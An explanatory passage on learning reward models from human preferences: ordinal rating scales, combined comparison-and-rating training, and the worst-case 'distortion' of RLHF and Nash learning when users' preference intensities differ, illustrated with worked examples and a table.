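*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that the preferred answer's rating is higher than the other's, which uses only the order of the ratings. But to produce a single score, the method averages the ratings as if they were equally spaced. Suppose one answer is sure to get a 5, while another has an even chance of a 1 or an 8. The first has the higher average, 5 to 4.5.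 If we relabel 8 as 10 and 9 as 11, the ratings stay in the same order, but the second answer's average rises to 5.5.

The paper also anchors the scale by training the model to rate bad answers 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. Like verbal labels on a rating scale, these anchors show whether an answer is acceptable but not how much better a good answer is than a normal one. Without the anchors, the version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best earlier model. The anchors cut its calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model puts an answer in the right quality group, so it is compatible with any spacing between the groups.

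Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on comparisons and ratings together. One output is trained on the comparisons, and others predict ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 88.8 for a regression model ten times its size. Both used the same 20,000 ratings, but the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons.

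Zhang and colleagues link the two kinds of training by proving that accurate scores guarantee accurate choice probabilities. An error in the score gap causes an error at most a quarter as large in the probability. But accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate scores, because a tiny error in a win rate near 100% means a large error in the score gap. Even a benchmark that tested probabilities would therefore poorly measure the largest gaps, which may matter most.

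### How much can developers lose when users disagree?

Maximizing average reward also requires trade-offs between people. If most users slightly prefer one answer and a few strongly prefer another, which answer is better on average depends on how much stronger the minority's preference is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons.

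They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are β times the utility gap. A larger β means more consistent choices. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any system could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best system.

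If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10.

We can see why in a case where β is 5 and there are many possible answers. For about 20% of users, one specialised answer has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. For everyone else, the specialised answer has a utility of 0 and each of the others has 0.1. When users compare the specialised answer with an ordinary one, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 38%, so it wins about half of all comparisons. The ordinary answers also tie with one another. Every pair therefore splits about evenly, and we can't tell from the data which answer is the specialised one, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

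The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of choosing the answer only four times as far from 50%. If each user made many comparisons, we could estimate their utilities separately and avoid the loss. A few comparisons per user might reveal patterns in their answers, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit still applies to a broad class of methods, including RLHF.

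RLHF can do worse than this limit because it fits one set of scores to everyone. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, which favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. If nothing restricts how far training can change the system, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 when β is 5.

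The loss can be greater when training has to stay close to the original system. Here is a case adapted from Gölz and colleagues' proof, again with a β of 5:

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve C, B gets a higher score than A. A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to affect the scores much. Now suppose the original system almost never produces C, and the limit on change keeps C rare. RLHF then favours B over A, although A's average utility is more than six times as high. Gölz and colleagues show that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β.

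An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses the win rates without converting them to scores. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix the developer could choose. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit above, so no method can offer a better guarantee from one comparison per user. The remaining loss comes from the missing information about intensity.

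These are worst cases, and real users may produce much smaller losses. Haghtalab and three new co-authors are more favourable in the title of a 2026 follow-up, where they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" (cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026).

Calculating distortion also requires more than a cardinal scale for each person. To average utilities across users, we have to assume that a utility of 1 means as much for one user as for another, which neither ratings nor comparisons can establish. Distortion also depends on where we put zero, because it is a ratio of averages. If we add 1 to every utility in the specialised-answer example, every gap and win rate stays the same, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.1.
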